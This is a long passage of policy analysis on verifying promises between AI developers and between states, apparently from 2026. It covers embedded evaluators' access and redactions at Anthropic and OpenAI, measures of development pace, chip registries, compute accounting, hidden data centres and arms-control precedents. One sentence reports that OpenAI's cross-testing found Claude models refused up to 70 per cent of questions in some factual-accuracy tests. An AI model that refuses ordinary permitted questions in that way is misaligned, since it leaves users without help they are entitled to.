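Employees can tell an evaluator about things it didn't know to look for. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

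Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects readers from rumors, and an attestation has some value to a rival because it puts OpenAI on record with a statement that might later prove false. But an employee who knows about a secret training run could give Apollo only a lead, and Apollo would have to find the evidence within the access OpenAI allows.

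Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for reasons the two sides dispute. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. All three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

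OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear but doesn't explain why the company dismissed him.

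A rival has reason to be less confident in either case. If OpenAI punished the researchers for talking to outsiders, other employees will learn to keep quiet. If the researchers did break the rules, their colleagues may still not know exactly what the rules allow, so it is safest for them to say little. B could reduce this problem by promising that no employee will suffer for answering an evaluator's questions and letting an outside arbitrator decide whether a disclosure went too far. NDTV reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help for the same reason.

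### What the evaluator may publish

A redaction right lets a company remove material from an evaluator's published report. Companies have gradually accepted limits on this right. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and treated the agreement's terms as confidential. A rival reading one of these assessments might not have known what the assessor was free to write.

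METR and Redwood accepted strict terms for their pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The summary still reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but a rival could not have known what else the full report contained.

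METR had a stronger position in its August-to-October assessment of Anthropic's pace of development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

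An evaluator's report is much more useful to a rival if the evaluator can disclose redactions. Suppose B has broken its promise to A and removes the proof from the report. If the evaluator can still state its conclusion and say that B removed the supporting evidence, A learns about the breach and knows how much it is taking on trust. If the evaluator has to keep silent about the redactions, A may read a reassuring report and become more confident that B is keeping its promise.

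Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic is one of the "other AI developers", so the redactions are meant to keep the evidence from the reader who most needs it.

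An evaluator who has seen the full text of a risk report can partly make up for its redactions. METR (2025) compared the complete and redacted versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that, on balance, the company's stated reasons justified the redactions. A rival that trusted METR could rely on this judgement without learning Anthropic's secrets. A pacing agreement could require the same check for every redaction.

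Anthropic accepted narrower redaction rights when METR's employee-like access began in October. It can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The assessment of Anthropic's pace had separate terms, as McCandlish pointed out, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

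At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say if redactions significantly affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so OpenAI can't hide them from its own overseers. But a rival wouldn't see the results it needs most, since a company that secretly raced ahead would probably do so with models it hadn't released.

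### The September pledges and what followed

So far, only METR's arrangement at Anthropic clearly comes near the employee-level access that both companies promised.

| Arrangement (2026) | Access | Publication | Does it match the September pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with access to code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose | It came before the pledge |
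| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September | More limited than METR's as of October | More limited than METR's as of October | Not yet |
| METR at Anthropic, 15 October | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, apart from three excluded categories | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Largely |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 16 November | Six people for four months, with agreed models and approved staff | Two reports, and Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | No |
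| METR at OpenAI, 16 November | The largest reinforcement learning run first, with a later assessment of monitoring planned | Under OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods | No, the scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 16 November | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | Redactions allowed, and nothing about internal-only models | No, by Transluce's own account |
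| Goodfire at OpenAI, 16 November | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | Unclear |

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI's agreements were inadequate. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She ridiculed the idea of an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

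OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the agreements as the start of a longer programme. OpenAI also linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to provide than employee-level access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and thought the company appeared to be retreating from the stronger promise.

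The critics are right about the November agreements. Transluce, which has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access. It is less clear that OpenAI has broken its promise, because Altman apparently set no deadline and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. A rival should lower its confidence a little now, and much more if the second round has the same limits.

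### The fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals

CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The worry has some basis, because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers could one day work for either. Outsiders might also try to steal what the evaluators know. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers took a key for using public AI models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case.

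OpenAI's protections during the summer pilot included having the researchers work on its devices, which never left the building, and having someone accompany them on site. The November protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

These protections affect a rival's confidence differently. Keeping laptops in the building makes theft harder without hiding anything from the evaluator. A cool-off period can stop an evaluator from moving straight to a competitor. An escort may protect secrets, but employees will probably speak less freely in front of one. Refusing to show a training run protects its secrets completely but makes the evaluation useless for that run.

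A company that fears theft and a company that is cheating will both ask for limits on what evaluators see. To help distinguish them, A could offer wide access under very tight physical security, with strict limits on the evaluators' next jobs. This should address most of an honest company's concerns but none of a cheating company's. If B still refuses, A should become more suspicious, though B might sincerely doubt that the security would work.

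### When rivals test each other directly

Rival companies have already tested each other's models without an intermediary. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviours such as flattering users and cooperating with misuse. It found that o3 was about as well aligned as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models followed the intended priority of instructions well but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

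Anthropic and OpenAI each had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, which an evaluator chosen by the company being tested may lack. A competitor also has reason to exaggerate faults, but anyone with access to the released models could check many of the claims. Each company also got to test the other's models in return for exposing its own.

However, it covered only models already on sale. B's released model would behave the same way whether B was pausing or secretly training a successor. Telling these cases apart requires evidence such as training logs and unreleased models, which neither company is likely to show a competitor directly. Direct testing could therefore accompany a pacing agreement but could hardly verify compliance with one.

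### From checking safety to checking a promise

The evaluators now inside AI companies mostly ask whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch the misbehavior. A company could do well on both questions while breaking a promise it made to a competitor to slow down. METR's remit at Anthropic comes closest to covering such a promise, because it includes the company's practices. For example, METR might be able to see whether Anthropic respects its 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research.

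METR's work has also come close to testing Anthropic's conditional promise to delay, which a dramatic acceleration of AI progress can help to trigger. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that this threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

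Even if Cotra is right, that would not show that Anthropic had to stop, because Anthropic's promise also depends on what its competitors have, and METR can't learn that from Anthropic's records.

A pacing agreement would have to add at least the following:

- Shared measures of pace. Both companies would define progress in the same way and agree in advance what counts as too fast.
- Equal access on both sides. The evaluators inside A and B would have the same rights to see records, question staff and report what they found.
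- A report that the counterparty receives. Each company would get a regular verdict on the other, whatever the public was allowed to read.

Unequal access would leave the more open company worse off, because it would reassure its rival without getting much reassurance back. Suppose evaluators would miss one breach in ten at A but half of all breaches at B. By the earlier formula, B would need to be only 33 per cent confident in A, while A would need to be 71 per cent confident in B. Anthropic would currently be in A's position if it made an agreement with OpenAI, since METR has much broader access at Anthropic.

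The easiest report to share would be a weekly yes-or-no verdict, like the one in the earlier sample clause. A could not use it to speed up its own research, so Anthropic's main reason for redacting evidence would not apply. The evaluator should also be allowed to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that it never has to clear B on the basis of doubtful records.

The report also has to arrive quickly. METR began its assessment of Anthropic's pace on 12 August and published it on 5 November. If a pacing agreement had relied on that assessment alone, a breach on the first day of the assessment could have gone undiscovered by the other side for 85 days (the detection lag), about twice as long as the six-week delay that Amodei announced later that month.

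### Measuring a company's pace

Training computation is probably the easiest part of a company's pace to measure, but measuring it can miss important changes. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. A promise to keep computation growing at the old rate would therefore not have stopped the acceleration.

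METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

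Suppose A and B had promised not to exceed 1.5 times their earlier rate. METR's main estimate would show a breach, but some alternative estimates would not. The companies would have to agree on one calculation beforehand. Otherwise, each would defend whichever one favoured it.

The evaluator also has to see unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

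Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but under a pacing agreement they would want low ones. B could hand the evaluator a weaker version of its model, or skip some of the work needed to bring out the model's full abilities. The evaluator should therefore choose which version to test and run the tests itself.

METR also looked at staff surveys, research headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. These measures can support a conclusion about pace, but few would make good limits on their own. Anthropic's staff reported that AI helped them dramatically, but METR found those reports difficult to interpret. B could also write less code without slowing its research.

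In November, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. If the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually appeared were p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

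A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so how fast it falls from one model to the next is a rough measure of progress.

Perplexity is useful for a pacing agreement because an evaluator could run both companies' models on the same unpublished text and report the results without describing how either company had trained them. Perplexity also changes gradually, so it can reveal an improvement too small to show up clearly on a benchmark.

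Comparing two companies' published perplexities could be badly misleading, however, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose A's model has a perplexity of 8 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and B's has a perplexity of 10 with tokens that average five. A's model uses log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte. B's uses log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per token, or about 0.66 bits per byte. B's model predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity, so the agreement should use bits per byte as its measure.

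Perplexity also measures progress in pretraining much better than progress in later stages. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at using tools or finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. So B could hold its perplexity steady for six months and spend the time on reinforcement learning. And a company that publishes its own figures decides which models to include, so a rival can't treat OpenAI's release as proof that no better model exists.

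A pacing agreement would probably need several measures, such as bits per byte for pretraining, a benchmark index for finished models and a limit on total computation. Using several would make evasion harder but also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent measures had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a breach, an honest company would have about a 14 per cent chance of failing at least one each time it was tested.

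## Checking a rival state through its chips, data centres and people

Evaluators inside American AI companies have desks, laptops and some access to internal systems. Few governments would give a foreign rival that much access, especially if their armed forces used the same data centres. Most proposals for checking states therefore begin with the specialised chips used to train AI models. These chips are relatively easy to count, few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

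Suppose states A and B each promise that nobody on their territory will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a single model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in about 29 days, and 1,000 would take about nine and a half months. A wants to know whether anyone in B is running training that would exceed the cap.

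Three long reports describe how A might find out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check everything the agreement requires. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how feasible dozens of individual mechanisms are and how long they would take to develop. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which kinds of agreement states could verify. The reports agree on a good deal, but they are not independent, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

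### Declaring and counting the chips

A and B would each first declare where their AI chips are, who owns them and what they are running. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up a registry of owners and locations in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, check the chips' identifying numbers, and install cameras to make sure no chips left between visits.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 2 per cent of the chips on B's list were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The same sample size works for a site with 5,000 chips or 500,000. But 2 per cent is only 100 chips at the smaller site and 10,000 at the larger, and 10,000 would be enough to reach the cap in a month. For the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips at the larger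 site, inspectors would have to check about 1,500.

Sampling can show that B's list contains chips that aren't there, but not that B left chips off it. A could detect unlisted new chips by following each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

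Existing chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI matched just 15 per cent of them to specific data centres, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If B had 1 per cent of that million in one secret building, it would have the 10,000 it needs.

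Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly how far away it was. It would sign each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country pass for a chip in another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state, and they estimate that a working system is two to four years away.

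### Finding out what the declared chips are doing

After inspectors confirm that B has 50,000 chips in a building, they still have to work out whether B is using them to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. This is difficult because both activities consist of the same basic arithmetic.

One way to check how B trained a model is to repeat parts of the training. B keeps a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A picks a few intervals at random, and a computer that both states trust repeats the calculation from one saved copy to the next. If the results don't match, B's log is false. This takes far less computation than the original run. But the trusted computer has to handle B's models and code, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.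 B might also invent a log that passes the test, and researchers are still developing ways to catch such forgeries. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method needs one to five years of work.

A log may be accurate but incomplete. Inspectors can look for omissions by estimating the chips' total work, for instance from their power use, and subtracting the work they have verified. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Its weakness is the margin of error. If inspectors couldn't explain 10 per cent of the activity in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained part would equal the output of 10,000 chips. Even honest operators would leave gaps, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that B logs as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

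B could avoid much of this bookkeeping by making its chips unsuitable for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. A pod could still answer customers' questions, because a text answer is only a few kilobytes. But the pods in a large training run have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange would involve 200 gigabytes and take 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit a second. A pod working alone would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

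States could introduce these limits in less than a year with existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows for such restrictions. But its cap of 10²⁴ operations is stricter, and one pod of H100s could reach it in seven and a half months. The limits would also hinder legitimate uses such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers learned to train models with fewer exchanges between sites.

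A newer proposal is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that records a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but can't practically be turned back into the data. Only the hashes go to A, which can later pick some at random and require B to produce the original data in a secure facility, which checks the data against the work B declared. If B had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

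The device also changes the timing of the traffic and other details in which B could hide a message. B could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but it would have trouble getting the model or its answers out. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They assume someone else guards the building, since an employee with a hard drive, or a second cable, would bypass the device.

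If none of these methods satisfied A, B could unplug the chips. With existing technology, inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, but B would lose all the chips' economic benefits.

Baker and colleagues group the technical methods into three layers and add three more layers that rely on people. Most of the lead times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | How it would catch a forbidden run | Readiness, lead time or cost | Main weakness |
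|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip signs a record of what it computed | At least two years for secure new chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion | States can rarely repair a design flaw after manufacture |
| Network taps | A separate device samples the data that chips exchange | Two to five years for versions that closely monitor each chip's work | The best versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
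| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical activity with declared work | Simple accounting within a year, but perhaps millions of sensors | A large margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the run | Could start soon, at fairly low cost | B can use a small and loyal team |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or the log | Could start soon, at fairly low cost | Staff can rehearse a false account |
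| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the run | Already in use, without B's consent | Other states can't easily check the findings |

### Searching for chips that nobody declared

An undeclared data centre has no taps, meters or inspectors, so A has to find it first. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements, including the three reports, and found that they focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as a breach requires less computation.

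They looked at what would expose buildings of different sizes. The times in the table are based on the same rough H100 speed as before.

| Hidden H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | What A might see from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | A site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size |
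| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 years | 9.5 months | Nothing distinctive, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide these buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

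B could also use several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level at which the classifier worked. They think a government determined to cheat would pay 30 per cent more to train across all 20, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to their six layers.

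A higher cap would be easier to enforce. Two of the eight proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take a hidden site with 10,000 H100s about eight years. But A might consider runs just below that cap far too dangerous to permit. Any cap would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a factor of about three a year, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 10²⁴ within two years to block the same models. B could then break it in one month with 1,000 hidden chips, instead of nine and a half.

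### What the people involved might reveal

A secret training run would also need people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect AI to do more of the work on future models, which would leave B with fewer people to keep quiet.

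To make disclosure more likely, Baker and colleagues would show employees some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so that employees can recognise a false declaration. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, making it harder for B to stop a particular employee from talking. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

The assumption that people act independently can be badly wrong, as the history of Soviet biological weapons shows. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect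 the laboratory. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme in detail.

Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme by then. If each had even a small independent chance of exposing it, somebody would almost certainly have done so much sooner. But they lived under the same secret police, and most knew only a small part of the work. A whistleblower programme in B would depend heavily on whether B's citizens believed inspectors could protect them.

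The United States and the Soviet Union did much better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. The other side's inspectors checked the numbers and watched as the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside an American plant in Utah, to monitor what left the factories.

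Inspectors can count chips and track them from the factory, as they could with the missiles. But after 1991 a single banned missile would have proved a breach of the INF Treaty, whereas A and B's agreement allows the chips and forbids only one way of using them. In this respect chips are more like the equipment in a biological laboratory, which can produce either vaccines or weapons. Counting them is therefore a good start, but it can't establish whether B is complying.

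### Adding the layers together

Several mediocre checks can add up to quite a good one. Suppose that in any year network taps have a 50 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run, power meters 40 per cent and interviews 30 per cent. If the three are independent, the probability that they all miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they have a 79 per cent chance of catching it.

The three layers may share a weakness, however. B could move the run to an undeclared site, where there are no taps or meters and inspectors don't know whom to interview. If there is a 30 per cent chance that such a weakness disables all three layers, the chance of catching the run falls from 79 per cent to about 55 per cent (0.7 × 0.79). If the weakness lasts, that chance can never exceed 70 per cent, however long the checks continue, whereas independent layers would catch the run about 99 per cent of the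 time within three years.

A would gain more from reducing the shared fault than from adding another layer. A fourth layer with a 30 per cent chance of success and the same fault would raise the yearly chance of success from 55 to 60 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared fault would raise it to 67 per cent.

These figures affect how much A has to trust B. If A caught every detected breach in time, it would need to be 51 per cent confident in B with independent layers and 69 per cent confident with the shared fault, using the earlier formula for the trust threshold. If B could reach the cap in a month, many discoveries within a year would come too late, and A would need more confidence.

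Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". They point out that the layers can also strengthen one another, because B would need engineers to sabotage a network tap, and any of them might reveal it. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the technical layers against a state trying to defeat them. Some versions of the taps and sensors would also send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, so B could defeat both by corrupting those computers.

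B would also choose the easiest way to cheat, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If A had a 79 per cent chance of catching a run at a declared site and a 20 per cent chance of catching one at a hidden site, B would use the hidden site. Better instruments at the declared sites would then make no difference, and A would need to be 80 per cent confident in B.

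### When inspection reveals too much

Even an honest B has reasons to refuse inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argued that inspections that reveal enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Two states might both prefer a limit on weapons and still fail to agree, because neither can prove it is complying without making itself less safe. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

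Suppose state A would need to visit 20 of state B's sites a year to be satisfied, but B could safely let inspectors into only 10. No number of visits is acceptable to both, even if both states are sincere. If better instruments let A learn as much from 8 visits, they could make a deal.

A full list of data centres shared under an AI agreement could help a state plan air strikes or sabotage. Baker and colleagues think B could accept this risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Records of what the chips are doing are more sensitive, because they could include military plans or a model that A would like to copy. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Engineers have proposed several ways to reduce this conflict.

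The first is confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. A and B agree on a program that will test B's records. B supplies the records in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only for that program. The chip then signs the result, so that A knows the program ran as agreed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but the pilot didn't have to withstand a hostile state with physical control of the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind.

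Another approach is to limit what the test reveals. A zero-knowledge proof convinces A that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simpler version is a test with only two possible results, yes or no. One result a week gives A at most 52 bits a year, while a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 16 trillion bits. A couldn't steal the model that way, but it could ask questions whose answers revealed a military secret. B would therefore want to see the questions first, and an insincere B could use them to prepare records that would pass.

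A and B could also build the equipment together. Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a data centre that both sides verify, perhaps in a neutral country. In Baker and colleagues' version, A supplies and guards the chips, while B controls the building and makes sure that only the agreed result leaves it. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden something in the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

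Their own device avoids this problem because the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, sends B a copy of every hash that A receives, so B can confirm on its own equipment that A is getting only hashes. This works for recording the traffic, but A and B would still need somewhere to check B's original data against the hashes. That check would eventually require a computer they both trust, though perhaps in one small facility instead of every data centre.

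The INF inspectors used a low-technology version of the same idea. The Votkinsk factory was still allowed to make a missile that looked like a banned one from the outside, so the Americans installed X-ray equipment at the gate. This let them check for the banned missile without learning everything about the permitted one.

These methods mainly protect secrets at declared sites. If A suspects that one of B's military bases contains hidden chips, it will probably want to look inside, and B may lose secrets even if there are no chips there. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. States that want an agreement later could follow this advice now.

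### How soon states could verify a cap

The three reports differ on whether states could verify a cap today. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon, because access can make up for missing technology. If B let inspectors read the code on its chips, for example, A would need new hardware much less. Harack and colleagues think states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that interviews and whistleblower programmes could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

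Much of this disagreement comes from what the reports assume about politics. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments that are as determined to cooperate as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover it. If Scher and Thiergart are right about the politics, intrusive inspection could begin quickly. A government that wants to be ready for less cooperative rivals should start developing the hardware now, since it can't do five years of work during a crisis.

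The three reports also differ on how small a data centre inspectors would need to monitor. Baker and colleagues cover uses of thousands of chips for several months. The other two reports forecast that developers will get better at training across many small sites, so they propose extending monitoring to smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten found that small sites are also the hardest to find, which supports this concern.

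Researchers disagree more narrowly about using outside measurements to distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between pods one of the most promising options. Baker and colleagues list classification from measurements such as power use only as a supplement, because it can't show what kind of model a developer is training. Both could be right, because Baker and colleagues want to verify a wide range of rules. Classification is much more useful for a simple cap, where A mainly needs to know whether a large training run is taking place.

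### Complying while preparing to leave

Even if inspections make A certain that B has not broken the cap, B may still be planning to leave the agreement. The cap limits training runs but not chips, so B can keep buying chips and use them to serve customers. With a million H100s, it could perform 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cap, within about 29 days of leaving. Its researchers could design the run in advance and test their ideas on small models without breaking any rule.

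Better inspections can make B's compliance less informative about its intentions. If inspectors would almost certainly catch a breach, an insincere B would obey the cap to avoid being caught, so a clean report would not change A's confidence in B's sincerity. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of insincere states would have cheated and been caught, and that A was 40 per cent confident that B was sincere. A clean report should then raise A's confidence to about 49 per cent.

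The later history of the INF Treaty shows that past compliance guarantees little. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Inspectors in the early 1990s had correctly confirmed that the declared Soviet missiles were gone, but Washington could not have learned from them what a later Russian government would want.

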